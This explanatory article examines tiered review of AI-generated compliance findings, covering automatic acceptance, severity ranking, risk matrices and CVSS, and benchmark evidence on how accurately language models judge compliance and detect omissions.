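# How much AI error to accept in compliance findings: automatic acceptance, human review and tiered systems

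## What a tiered review system for compliance findings does

Compliance is the work of keeping an organisation within the law, regulators' requirements, its contracts and its own policies. Much of this work consists of checking whether something meets a rule or requirement. The verdict of each check is a compliance finding, even when the verdict is that nothing is wrong. Many organisations now use AI to produce findings. A tiered review system sorts these findings by how much harm a mistake would do, accepts the less serious ones without a check, and sends the more serious ones to a person.

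A company's policy might require every supplier that holds customer data to report a breach within 72 hours. An AI model that reads a supplier's contract and finds only a promise to report "promptly" would mark the clause as non-compliant. Findings about security controls are often simpler. In FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?*, Supradeep Appkionda, co-founder of the compliance software firm 4CRisk.ai, gives the monitoring of password changes as a yes-or-no case, in which the organisation either has met the control or has not. Flagged payments involve an extra step. A bank's monitoring software raises an alert because a transfer resembles earlier frauds, but there is no finding until a person or a model concludes that the payment is suspicious or innocent.

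Banks show most clearly why people cannot check all of this one item at a time. One global bank's AI platform monitors more than a billion transactions a month, according to Rowena (2026), in *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI*. PYMNTS, in *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, gives the example of a team that can investigate roughly 1,000 alerts a week while the bank's systems raise several thousand, so that a backlog forms at once and keeps growing. Buying more AI has not made the problem go away. Bacudo (2026), in *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay*, reports a survey by the research firm 1LoD in which more than 90% of institutions still worked in alert-heavy conditions and 52% called false positives a highly significant problem. (Shield, which sells surveillance software, commissioned the survey.)

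### Check everything, check nothing, or check by rank

Having a person confirm every finding seems cautious, but it is expensive, and the checks get worse as the number of findings grows. Muqtadir Ahmad Khan's *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls* describes analysts who must clear hundreds of weak name matches per shift and cope by rubber-stamping them. A genuine match can then be missed even though a person has signed off on it.

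At the other extreme, nobody checks the AI's findings. Few organisations would choose this openly, but some may drift into it. More than 83% of respondents to Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) said they use AI, but only about 25% said their organisation had a strong governance framework for it. Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do them. This is a correlation, and teams that skip these checks may well be careless in other ways too.

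In a tiered review system, how a finding is checked depends on its severity rank. This rank (low, medium, high or critical) reflects the harm that would follow if the finding were wrong or if nobody addressed it. Findings that the organisation handles in the same way form a tier. In the lower tier, it uses automatic acceptance, which means treating an AI finding as settled without a person checking it.

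Meta's reviews of new product features are a well-known and disputed example. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire, in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and then verify for themselves that they had met the requirements. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those no human assessed, though the documents also showed it was considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, rejected the account, saying that AI makes no risk decisions at Meta and that the software applies rules people wrote in advance and sends anything it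 flags or does not cover to a person.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as automatic acceptance. If no person looks at a particular launch, the company has automatically accepted the finding for that launch, no matter who wrote the rules behind the finding. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, later described a system in which AI usually does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Protti gives no error rates.

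### One finding, from alert to audit

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates Hong Kong's banks, gives a more detailed account of a working system in *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023), a set of case studies on technology used against money laundering. It calls the bank that uses the system "Bank B". The figures are three years old, but the sequence of steps is still a good guide to how tiering works.

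Suppose a recently opened account receives a run of transfers and the bank's monitoring system raises an alert. A machine-learning model that the bank trained on past alerts and investigators' conclusions about them gives the alert a risk score. The score depends partly on the account's age, any earlier suspicious transaction report, and whether the customer is a politically exposed person (someone in prominent public office, or close to someone who is). If the score falls below a threshold set by the bank, the software closes the alert. Otherwise, the alert is graded low, medium or high and sent to an investigator.

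The software reopens a closed alert if certain conditions occur within 90 days. Staff also check a sample of closed alerts by hand, correct any wrong scores and retrain the model on the corrections. Bank B closed 7% of its alerts this way. The whole system, which also gathered the case data on one screen, saved each investigator one to three hours a day. The bank was reassured that few closed alerts had to be reopened, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because an alert reopens only under conditions that someone anticipated.

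The general design also gives each finding a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely the finding is to be right. After the AI produces, ranks and scores a finding, the organisation either accepts it automatically or has a person review it. Auditors later sample the findings the organisation accepted. The automation rate is the share of all findings accepted automatically, and a wrong finding accepted this way is called an escaped error.

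Bank B handles suspected payment fraud a little differently. Its software blocks the most suspicious payments, releases the least suspicious and delays the rest for human review. This makes sense because the bank can lift a mistaken block within hours, though the customer will be angry, whereas it may be unable to recover money it has released to a fraudster.

### Four ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a finding of a violation where there is none. It wastes the time of staff and of the people affected, such as a supplier who must renegotiate a good clause or a customer whose payment stops. Another bank in the HKMA's study, Bank A, said that its growing library of fraud rules had made interrupted payments more likely.

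A missed violation is one that the AI does not report or marks as compliant. It harms the people the rule is meant to protect, such as fraud victims or customers whose data leaks, and then the organisation, which may be fined. Missed violations are also much harder to count. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, recommends tracking both precision (the share of alerts that are truly suspicious) and recall (the share of suspicious cases that the model flags). But its definition of recall covers only *known* suspicious cases, so a violation that nobody discovers does not lower the figure.

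The other two errors concern the severity grade. Under-ranking gives a finding a lower grade than it deserves. The verdict may still be correct, but if the AI reports a defective clause and grades it "low", nobody reads the report. This harms the same people as a missed violation. Rowena describes a similar case at a large Hong Kong bank, where a new model rated as high-risk 42% of the customers whom the old model had rated medium. The bank escalated 70% of those customers for investigation and eventually dropped 40% over concerns about financial crime. These ratings were of customers rather than single findings, but the mechanism is the same.

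The harm from over-ranking a finding is easy to miss because the finding itself only gets more attention than it needs. The extra review takes up reviewers' time, makes customers wait longer for an answer, and leaves less time for the serious findings in the same queue.

### Severity is not confidence

Severity is how bad an error would be, and confidence is about how likely an error is. An AI may be almost certain about a sanctions check that could lead to a prosecution, yet quite unsure whether an internal policy document has the right review date. Areg Nzsdejan, chief executive of the compliance software firm Cardamon, asks in the FinTech Global article whether a machine can own a decision with even a 0.01% chance of a mistake that leads to criminal liability. A system that sorted findings by confidence alone would accept that one without review. If it sorted by severity alone, it would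 accept every low-severity finding, including types that the AI gets wrong half the time.

Bank B's risk score combines likelihood and harm. It is fundamentally an estimate of how likely an alert is to be genuine, but the customer's public office also affects it, which could reflect a higher chance of crime or worse consequences if a crime has occurred. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether an alert is probably innocent or would do little damage if it were genuine. The Wolfsberg Group makes the related point that a model's output is a probability, so a bank has to agree in advance what chance of missing something it will accept. That is a question of risk appetite, the general amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take.

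A "compliant" verdict also needs a severity rank, even though it reports no problem. The rank has to come from the requirement the AI was checking, because a wrong "compliant" on a sanctions check does the same harm as a missed sanctions breach.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, an AI produces 10,000 findings a month. It ranks 1,000 of them critical or high, and people review all of those. The organisation automatically accepts the other 9,000, which the AI ranks medium or low, so the automation rate is 90%. Of the 10,000 findings, 100 are truly critical. People review 95 of these, but the AI ranks the other 5 medium or low, so nobody reviews them. A review costs 30 currency units, and the cost of an error depends on the finding's true rank, not the rank the AI gave it.

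| True rank of the finding | Cost of one error |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 100 |
| Medium | 1,000 |
| High | 30,000 |
| Critical | 1,000,000 |

Reviewing only the top group costs 30,000 a month, which is 270,000 less than reviewing everything. The system has to use rank and confidence together because the expected cost of an error depends on both. A low-ranked finding with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected error cost of 20, which is less than the price of a review. A critical finding with a 0.1% chance of being wrong has an expected error cost of 1,000, so it is worth reviewing even though the AI is far more confident in it.

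The weak point is the 5 critical findings among the 9,000. An unnoticed error in one of them costs 1,000,000, or nearly four months of savings.

### The case for and the case against

The case for tiering is that reviewers have limited attention and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Alex Mercer, who heads the innovation lab at Zeidler Group, argues in the FinTech Global article that "any compliance decision could be safe to automate" if the firm can live with the consequences of getting it wrong. On this view there is no fixed list of safe decisions, and a firm should bring people back in as the consequences of an error grow more serious. Rick Grashel, chief technology officer of Red Oak, says some firms might automate the approval of fact sheets for institutional investors, while others would never do so for market commentary aimed at the public. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade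 on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time", but added that such systems need human checks and balances. The invented example supports tiering for the 9,000, because most of them are not worth 30 each to check.

The case against a tiered system is that it depends on how findings are ranked, and ranking may be the part that AI does worst. Nzsdejan, who is otherwise keen on automation, names "How severe is this exposure?" as a question on which experienced professionals disagree. Appkionda warns that a small mistake repeated across thousands of transactions can go unnoticed for weeks or months. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking that missed significant risks,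 and that pushing automation too far would inevitably make reviews worse. Khan goes furthest, arguing that AI should recommend but never close an alert by itself. Khan is a marketing lead at LatentBridge, a company that provides AI for compliance, and most of the people in the FinTech Global article also work for vendors, so there are commercial interests on both sides. Khan's own evidence also weakens the case for this rule. If tired analysts already rubber-stamp alerts, they may rubber-stamp AI recommendations too, and the organisation would pay for 10,000 reviews but get far fewer real ones. Khan answers that AI can assemble the evidence, leaving analysts time to think, while managers monitor how often analysts overrule it. That might work, but it depends on how many wrong findings reviewers correct when the AI has already supplied an answer.

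## How accurate AI compliance findings are

How much reviewers have to correct depends first on how often the AI is wrong, which varies widely between tests. On clear rules, some models have reached the expected verdict more than nine times in ten. In a test that needed expert judgement, the best model found fewer than half of the real defects. Results vary partly because of the tasks, partly because of the age of the models, and partly because of the reference standard, meaning the answers that the testers treated as correct. Most of the tests concern large language models (LLMs), which read and write text.

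### Agreement with legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act. The researchers had an LLM write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems in fields such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, such as those on record-keeping and human oversight. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

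Six legal experts (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) then judged the excerpts, with three experts scoring each one from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models released in 2024 and 2025 did the same task with nearly the same instructions, but only the experts could look things up.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They therefore disagreed about a third as much as they would have if they had scored at random. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

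The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the median of the three experts' scores. Weighted kappa measures how closely two sets of scores agree, giving more weight to larger gaps. In the version used here, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Gemini's score was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

The figures 0.863 and 0.651 don't show that the model is a better judge than the lawyers, because the two statistics measure different things. A median is also steadier than any single expert's score because it drops the outlier. Three experts scored one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, and the comparison used the median of 5, leaving out the dissenting 1. Kappa is also not an error rate. A one-point difference between 3 and 4 may decide whether a company fixes its documentation, while one between 4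 and 5 may change nothing.

For automatic acceptance, the direction of the errors matters at least as much as their number. OpenAI's o3 mini, a small model from early 2025, scored above the median expert in 54.2% of cases and below in only 1.7%. Almost all of its mistakes were therefore lenient, and a lenient mistake can become a missed violation. Better models are also biased. Grok 4 agreed with the experts nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did (0.829), but it scored 0.24 points too high on average, while Gemini scored 0.23 points too low. An organisation that accepts "compliant" verdicts without a check would be safer with a model that scores too low. Changing the instructions does not easily fix leniency. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" answers, it became less lenient but also agreed less with the experts.

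Real assessments are probably harder than this. The experts found the excerpts plausible, but each one was short and covered a single article. A real assessor may also have to read source code, interview staff and ask the company follow-up questions.

### Clear rules and judgement calls

EQS Group, which sells compliance software, ran a broader test on 120 tasks, from classifying policies to drafting investigation plans. A jury of compliance professionals graded the open-ended answers. The six models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024 or 2025. *Where in the Loop?* (Holmes, 2025) reports that accuracy was routinely above 90% on clear, rule-based work. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. Holmes is a director at EQS, so this is a vendor's account of its own test, but its advice to choose carefully and keep people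 involved makes it more than a simple advertisement.

EQS Group repeated the test with four newer models in its *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored highest with 87.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 87.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 86.1%. The best models in the earlier round had already passed 85%, so the top score rose little, and most of the improvement was in drafting. Because the overall score includes drafting, 87.6% is not the share of compliance findings that GPT-5.4 gets right.

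GPT-5.4 also scored above 90% on each step of a simulated conflict-of-interest review: classifying the case, assessing its risk, routing it to a reviewer and proposing a remedy. EQS Group tested each step separately. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right in 66% of cases. Real errors are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher, or lower if an early mistake causes errors in later steps.

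High accuracy can also be misleading when the test cases are easy. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave models a case and a rule and asked whether the case complied. They used up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas, including finance and data protection, and took the correct answers from regulators' enforcement texts. Four general-purpose models from 2024 were 90% to 92% accurate. When the researchers deleted the rule and asked again, only 5% to 8% of verdicts changed, and accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points. Even turning "must" into "must not" in the rule changed only 6% to 14% of verdicts.

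Sadhu and colleagues think the main reason is that many cases are easy to judge without the rule, not that the models simply ignore rules. This is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves a problem for organisations with unusual rules. If a company requires suppliers to report a data breach within 24 hours when most contracts allow 72, a model that relies on its general sense of a good clause could approve the wrong contracts and still do well on a public test. The models in this experiment were small or old, and newer ones may follow rules more closely. An organisation can check this by repeating the experiment on its own rules, reversing a requirement to see whether the verdict changes.

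The test with the newest named model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), used real documents. For *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a checker for corporate loans during an internship at Erste Bank in Austria. The model turned the bank's lending policy into 36 rules, then checked 11 loan applications against each rule, for a total of 396 checks.

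| Verdict | Number of checks |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception (a permitted deviation that staff must document) | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

The system flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions (85%) that the bank already knew were in the applications. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%. The system also found exceptions and gaps that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It tended to flag too much, which is safer than flagging too little.

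Voboril went through only selected findings with an expert, so the study gives no error rate. It is therefore unknown how many of the 290 "compliant" verdicts were wrong. This matters for a tiered system because those are the verdicts an organisation would most like to accept automatically.

### When models disagree with one another

An organisation that cannot check every finding might have several models assess each case and send a person only the cases on which they disagree. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) tried this on software projects in *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests code automatically, following a configuration file called a workflow. The researchers wrote a checklist of 30 criteria from GitHub's documentation and applied it to 95 workflows, for a total of 2,850 checks.

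Four small models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral 0.3 and Phi-4) did all the checks. All four agreed on 27% of them and three agreed on another 39%, which left 988 disputed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reviewed the disputed checks and gave the same answer as the larger group in 564 of them. The other 424, which were 43% of the disputed checks and 15% of the total, needed human review. The researchers reviewed a sample of 79 by hand and left the rest out of their later analysis.

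The largest group of disagreements, 23% of those analysed, concerned how a workflow defines its jobs and the machines they run on. Another 19% concerned inputs and conditions. Some models marked a workflow as faulty for not validating user input, although it took none. In other cases, models required explicit error handling where the build tool already stops on an error. Models also applied different security standards, and some required a security scan in every workflow. A better model might solve the input and error-handling problems, but the security problem needs a clearer rule because the checklist left the standard undefined.

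The evidence for GPT-5 as a referee is mixed. Abrokwah and Ghaleb report 87% agreement with expert judgement on the 79 cases, but only 48% accuracy on 295 hand-checked judgements. Those figures are hard to reconcile, although the hand-checked set was unusually difficult because it came from the disputed cases. Gemma 3 had the highest agreement rate of the four small models, 90%, but only 25% accuracy on the hand-checked set. Even allowing for the set's difficulty, the gap is a good reason not to treat agreement as a substitute for accuracy.

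Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), on extracting data from company filings, describes an audit of 220 filings in which four models had all found no covenant threshold. (A covenant is a promise a borrower makes to a lender, such as keeping debt below a certain level.) When LLMs reread the full filings, they found a threshold in 16 of them. All 16 misses came from one processing rule that the four models shared, and a system that sent only disagreements to a person would have accepted all 16 errors.

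### Why accuracy hides missed violations

A model can be accurate without being very useful when most items are fine. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had models check 13 engineering requirements from a NASA design challenge for defects, such as being ambiguous, incomplete or unnecessary. Three evaluators judged the requirements separately and then agreed on one set of answers. Of the 117 yes-or-no judgements in that set, about 26% were that a defect was present, so a model that flagged nothing would have been about 74% accurate.

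Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had a median accuracy of 74% over 100 runs. It found only 33% of the defects and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound items. GPT-5 found 47% of the defects, the most of the ten models, but raised false alarms on 24% of the sound items. Its successors found fewer defects. GPT-5.5, also released in April 2026, found 30%. Results also varied between runs. With the same requirements and instructions, Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the defects, depending on the run.

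This is a small test in engineering rather than law, and the models received only brief instructions and no examples. GPT-5 found 61% of the defects in another set of 20 weaker requirements, which had more obvious faults. But much compliance work uses the same format, and an organisation that looked only at the 74% would learn almost nothing about the violations it missed.

Money-laundering alerts present the same problem. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared several ways of deciding which alerts to investigate. Its main data set held 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on a real bank's confidential data, so the correct answer for each alert was already known. The paper describes its LLMs only as a high-capacity general-purpose model and a smaller, cheaper one, so readers can't tell how old the models are. In the table, low precision means many false alarms,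 and low recall means many missed suspicious alerts.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rules and thresholds | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Machine learning on alert data | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on networks of transactions | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| LLM alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| LLM with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| LLM with retrieved evidence and extra checks | 0.53 | 0.75 |

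The LLM alone did worse than ordinary machine learning. It improved a great deal when it had to retrieve and cite evidence such as bank policies, customer records and similar past cases. The final version also changed key facts in an alert to see whether the recommendation changed too. It had by far the highest precision of any method and would save investigators a lot of time, but it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the crude rules did. The LLM system would therefore suit a bank that wants to cut its workload better than one that plans to automatically close the alerts it doesn't escalate.

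### Why a missing item is harder to notice than a wrong one

Many violations are omissions, such as a contract without a breach clause or a file without a signature. The best evidence that LLMs are bad at noticing omissions comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that compare a consultation transcript with the clinical note written from it and flag problems. Fox works at Composo, which runs such judges commercially.

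The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, such as an allergy, and in 202 they added or altered something. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

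In practice, a judge sees one note without an error-free version to compare it with, and judges did worse under that condition. When told to check for completeness and answer yes or no, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the error-free notes.

These judges used a GPT model that was not allowed to reason before answering. Allowing more reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved the detection of added content, so the gap between the two remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, showed the same gap. In two designs, it scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content.

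Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge model can compare a false statement with the source, but has no text to compare when a statement is missing. They draw on AbsenceBench, a 2025 study that traced the weakness to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs pieces of text, because it can't weigh text that isn't there. People may have this weakness to a lesser degree. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

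*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some of them incomplete. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, even though they often suggested additions. They proposed about one unneeded addition for every list that was already complete.

The requirements study only weakly supports this idea. Claude Opus 4.7 typically missed half of the completeness defects, but it also missed half of the ambiguity defects and did far worse on unnecessary or incorrect requirements. Shefa and colleagues found that it never detected an unnecessary requirement. Recognising one requires understanding what the whole system is for, so missing content is clearly not the only kind of defect that models have trouble detecting.

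Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of closed questions helps detect omissions. When Fox and colleagues had a system list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most of the omissions. They did worst when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the single prompt caught four and the other system caught none.

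This is easier in compliance work because the rules often list what to look for. Opus 4.8 noticed that one loan application lacked an industry risk analysis and that another had an empty section on environmental and social risk, and in both cases a rule specified what to check. One of its two failures on the known exceptions resembles the restated facts in the clinical notes. The new loan had no covenants, but the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to.

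### What reviewing the findings cannot recover

If people review only the violations that an AI reports, they can remove false alarms but cannot add the violations it missed. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the best system of Torres and colleagues would escalate 75, along with about 67 innocent ones. Investigators who never made a mistake would clear all 67 innocent customers and confirm all 75 suspicious cases. They would still miss the other 25, and hiring more investigators for the same queue would not change that.

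Whether anyone can recover the 25 depends on what the system records. An alert that the AI dismissed stays on record, so a person can reopen it. A system that gives a separate verdict on every rule, as Voboril's does, also records its wrong "compliant" verdicts, so a person can check them. But if an organisation asks a model to list the problems in a contract, a problem that the model overlooks is not recorded. It has no severity rank, so it cannot reach the tier that people review, and a person can find it only by going back to the contract.

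A system that gives a verdict on every rule can still miss violations if the model left a rule out when it drew up the list. The lending policy had 90 numbered paragraphs, and the checker used 36 rules. Many of the other paragraphs dealt with matters that a loan application does not contain, such as approval procedures, but any paragraph the model dropped by mistake would go unchecked on every loan. Voboril had the model draw up the list five times, and all 16 rules that an expert considered critical were on it every time. Checking the list this way takes little effort, and it matters more than checking any single verdict, because an error in the list affects every application.

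### What counts as an error when experts disagree

All of these error rates depend on someone's idea of the right answer. The tests used very different ones.

| Test | Models | What counted as the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marino and colleagues | Ten, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | The median of three legal experts |
| EQS Group | Ten, from 2024 to early 2026 | For open-ended tasks, a jury of compliance professionals |
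| Sadhu and colleagues | Five, all from 2024 | Regulators' enforcement texts |
| Voboril | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 13 exceptions the bank already knew about |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb | Four small models (2024 and 2025), with GPT-5 as referee | The researchers' own review of a sample |
| Torres and colleagues | One large and one smaller, undated | Labels in artificial data |
| Shefa and colleagues | Ten, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A consensus of three evaluators |
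| Fox and colleagues | A GPT model (undated) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Errors the researchers planted |

None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the model families that lead at the end of 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes, perhaps far fewer. Holmes reports a gain of 17 percentage points between older and newer models within nine months. But the GPT models in the requirements test got worse after GPT-5, so an organisation cannot assume that an upgrade will improve its findings and has to test them again whenever the model changes.

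Planted errors are the clearest standard because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong, but real violations may look different. A list of violations that staff have already found is realistic but incomplete. The loan checker found some that staff had missed, and a strict comparison with the 13 known exceptions would have counted those as false alarms.

Expert opinion is often the only standard available for legal questions, and it is the least stable. Much of the disagreement that Marino and colleagues measured came from two experts, one much stricter than the others and one more lenient. Without them, alpha would have risen from 0.651 to 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing experts after seeing the results. An organisation can reduce this kind of disagreement by training its reviewers on shared examples, though training cannot remove uncertainty in the law itself.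 Courts had not yet interpreted the AI Act at the time of the experts' work, so some excerpts may not have had a settled answer.

Disagreement between experts limits how small an error rate anyone can measure. Suppose two experts each judge the same 1,000 findings as right or wrong, and they differ on 80. One of them must be wrong about each of those 80, so at least one expert has made 40 or more errors. An organisation cannot use that expert's answers alone to show that its AI makes fewer than 10 errors in 1,000, because the expert made at least 40.

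It makes more sense to count the findings the experts agree on separately from those they disagree on. If the AI contradicts both experts on 9 of the 920 findings they agree on, its rate of clear errors is about 1%. Two experts can share a mistake, just as four models can, but this is less likely if they work independently. The other 80 findings don't belong in the error rate, because qualified people differ on them. The organisation has to decide whether to accept either answer in such cases or send them to a person.

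## How findings are ranked by severity, and how AI gets the rank wrong

That decision usually depends on the finding's severity rank. An organisation can look up the rank in a table of likelihood and impact, calculate it from defined attributes, or base it on the importance of the system or requirement involved. AI models can help with each method, but ranking a problem seems to be harder for them than finding it.

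### Likelihood and impact

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of a harmful event on one axis and its severity on the other, and each cell has a rank. It is quick to use and familiar to most compliance teams, but it can put risks in the wrong order.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that uses the matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. The matrix ranks the first leak medium, because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second high. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

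A better grid can reduce such mistakes but can't eliminate them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. If risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, points of equal risk lie on a curve, but the borders between cells are straight, so some larger risks will always fall on the wrong side of a border. Cox proved that a three-by-three grid with three ranks has only one acceptable layout under a few modest conditions, one of which is that every top-ranked risk must be larger than every bottom-ranked one. In that layout, the lowest rank fills the row for unlikely events and the column for mild ones, the highest rank covers only the opposite corner, and the middle rank covers the rest.

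Even this layout ranks some risks in the wrong order. Suppose harm ranges from nothing to 1,000,000 currency units and each axis is split into equal thirds. A violation with a 30% chance of costing 1,000,000 has an expected cost of 300,000, but it ranks low because 30% is in the bottom third. A violation with a 35% chance of costing 350,000 has an expected cost of 122,500, but it ranks medium.

Matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox showed that they can then rank risks less accurately than chance. Compliance violations often follow this pattern, since late paperwork is common and sanctions breaches are rare. Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as good for getting timely results in a risk workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that they mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. His defence is fair for workshops, where people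 can challenge a rank that looks wrong, but in a tiered system a finding with a low rank may get no further review.

If severity means harm, likelihood doesn't belong in a severity rank. Including it would give an unlikely but ruinous violation a low rank, putting it in the group that the organisation accepts automatically.

### A formula over defined attributes

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these scores. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

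In CVSS 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about the flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. The last, called scope, is whether an attack can affect something under a different security authority. Each answer has a fixed weight. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, which adds a sub-score for impact to one for exploitability, multiplies the total by 1.08 if the scope changes, and caps the result at 10.

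| Score | Rank |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 9.0 to 10.0 | Critical |

Two people who disagree about a CVSS score can find which answer they differ on. But the basic score ignores where the flaw is, so a test computer and a payroll server with the same flaw get the same rank. CVSS has optional attributes to account for location. According to the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, one group of attributes in version 4.0 reaches its higher level only if the flaw seriously damages something the organisation has marked as very important, such as a particular system's confidentiality.

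A compliance team could write a similar formula for its own findings, using facts such as how many customers a violation affects and whether the organisation must report it to a regulator.

### Ranks that pass from one thing to another

Under IT-Grundschutz, the security standard of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), staff first rate how much protection each business process needs (normal, high or very high) for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the *maximum principle*, anything that supports several processes takes the highest rating among them. If one server runs both payroll and the canteen menu, it needs as much protection as payroll does.

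*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) describes two adjustments to a system's rating. The cumulative effect raises the rating of a machine that runs many moderately important programs, because they would all fail together. The distribution effect lowers the rating of a system that handles only a harmless part of an important process, such as a server that stores encrypted data without the keys. Where the rules give different results, the highest one applies, so a reduction often has no effect.

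The same idea works for findings. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how Customer.io, a messaging company, ranks a software change that touches several areas by the riskiest of them. Taking the highest rank prevents minor matters from diluting a serious one. But this rule can only raise ranks, so in a closely connected organisation almost everything may end up ranked high. In the BSI's example company, 102 of 133 confidentiality ratings are high and 13 are normal.

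### Judging each finding, or fixing ranks by subject

An organisation can ask an AI to judge how serious each finding is, or it can decide beforehand that certain subjects are always serious. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells AI tools, combines the two when reviewing pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to its code. One of Google's Gemini models reads each change and labels it HIGH or LOW. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity should be HIGH, and a person must approve them. Changes to styling, tests or documentation should be LOW, and an AI agent can approve them.

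The subjects are therefore fixed, but a model still decides which subject a change belongs to. It labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, so 7% to 8% of the changes that most needed human review could have gone without it. Vercel also treats any change to 100 or more files as HIGH and always requires a designated human reviewer for certain parts of the code, and the model cannot override either rule.

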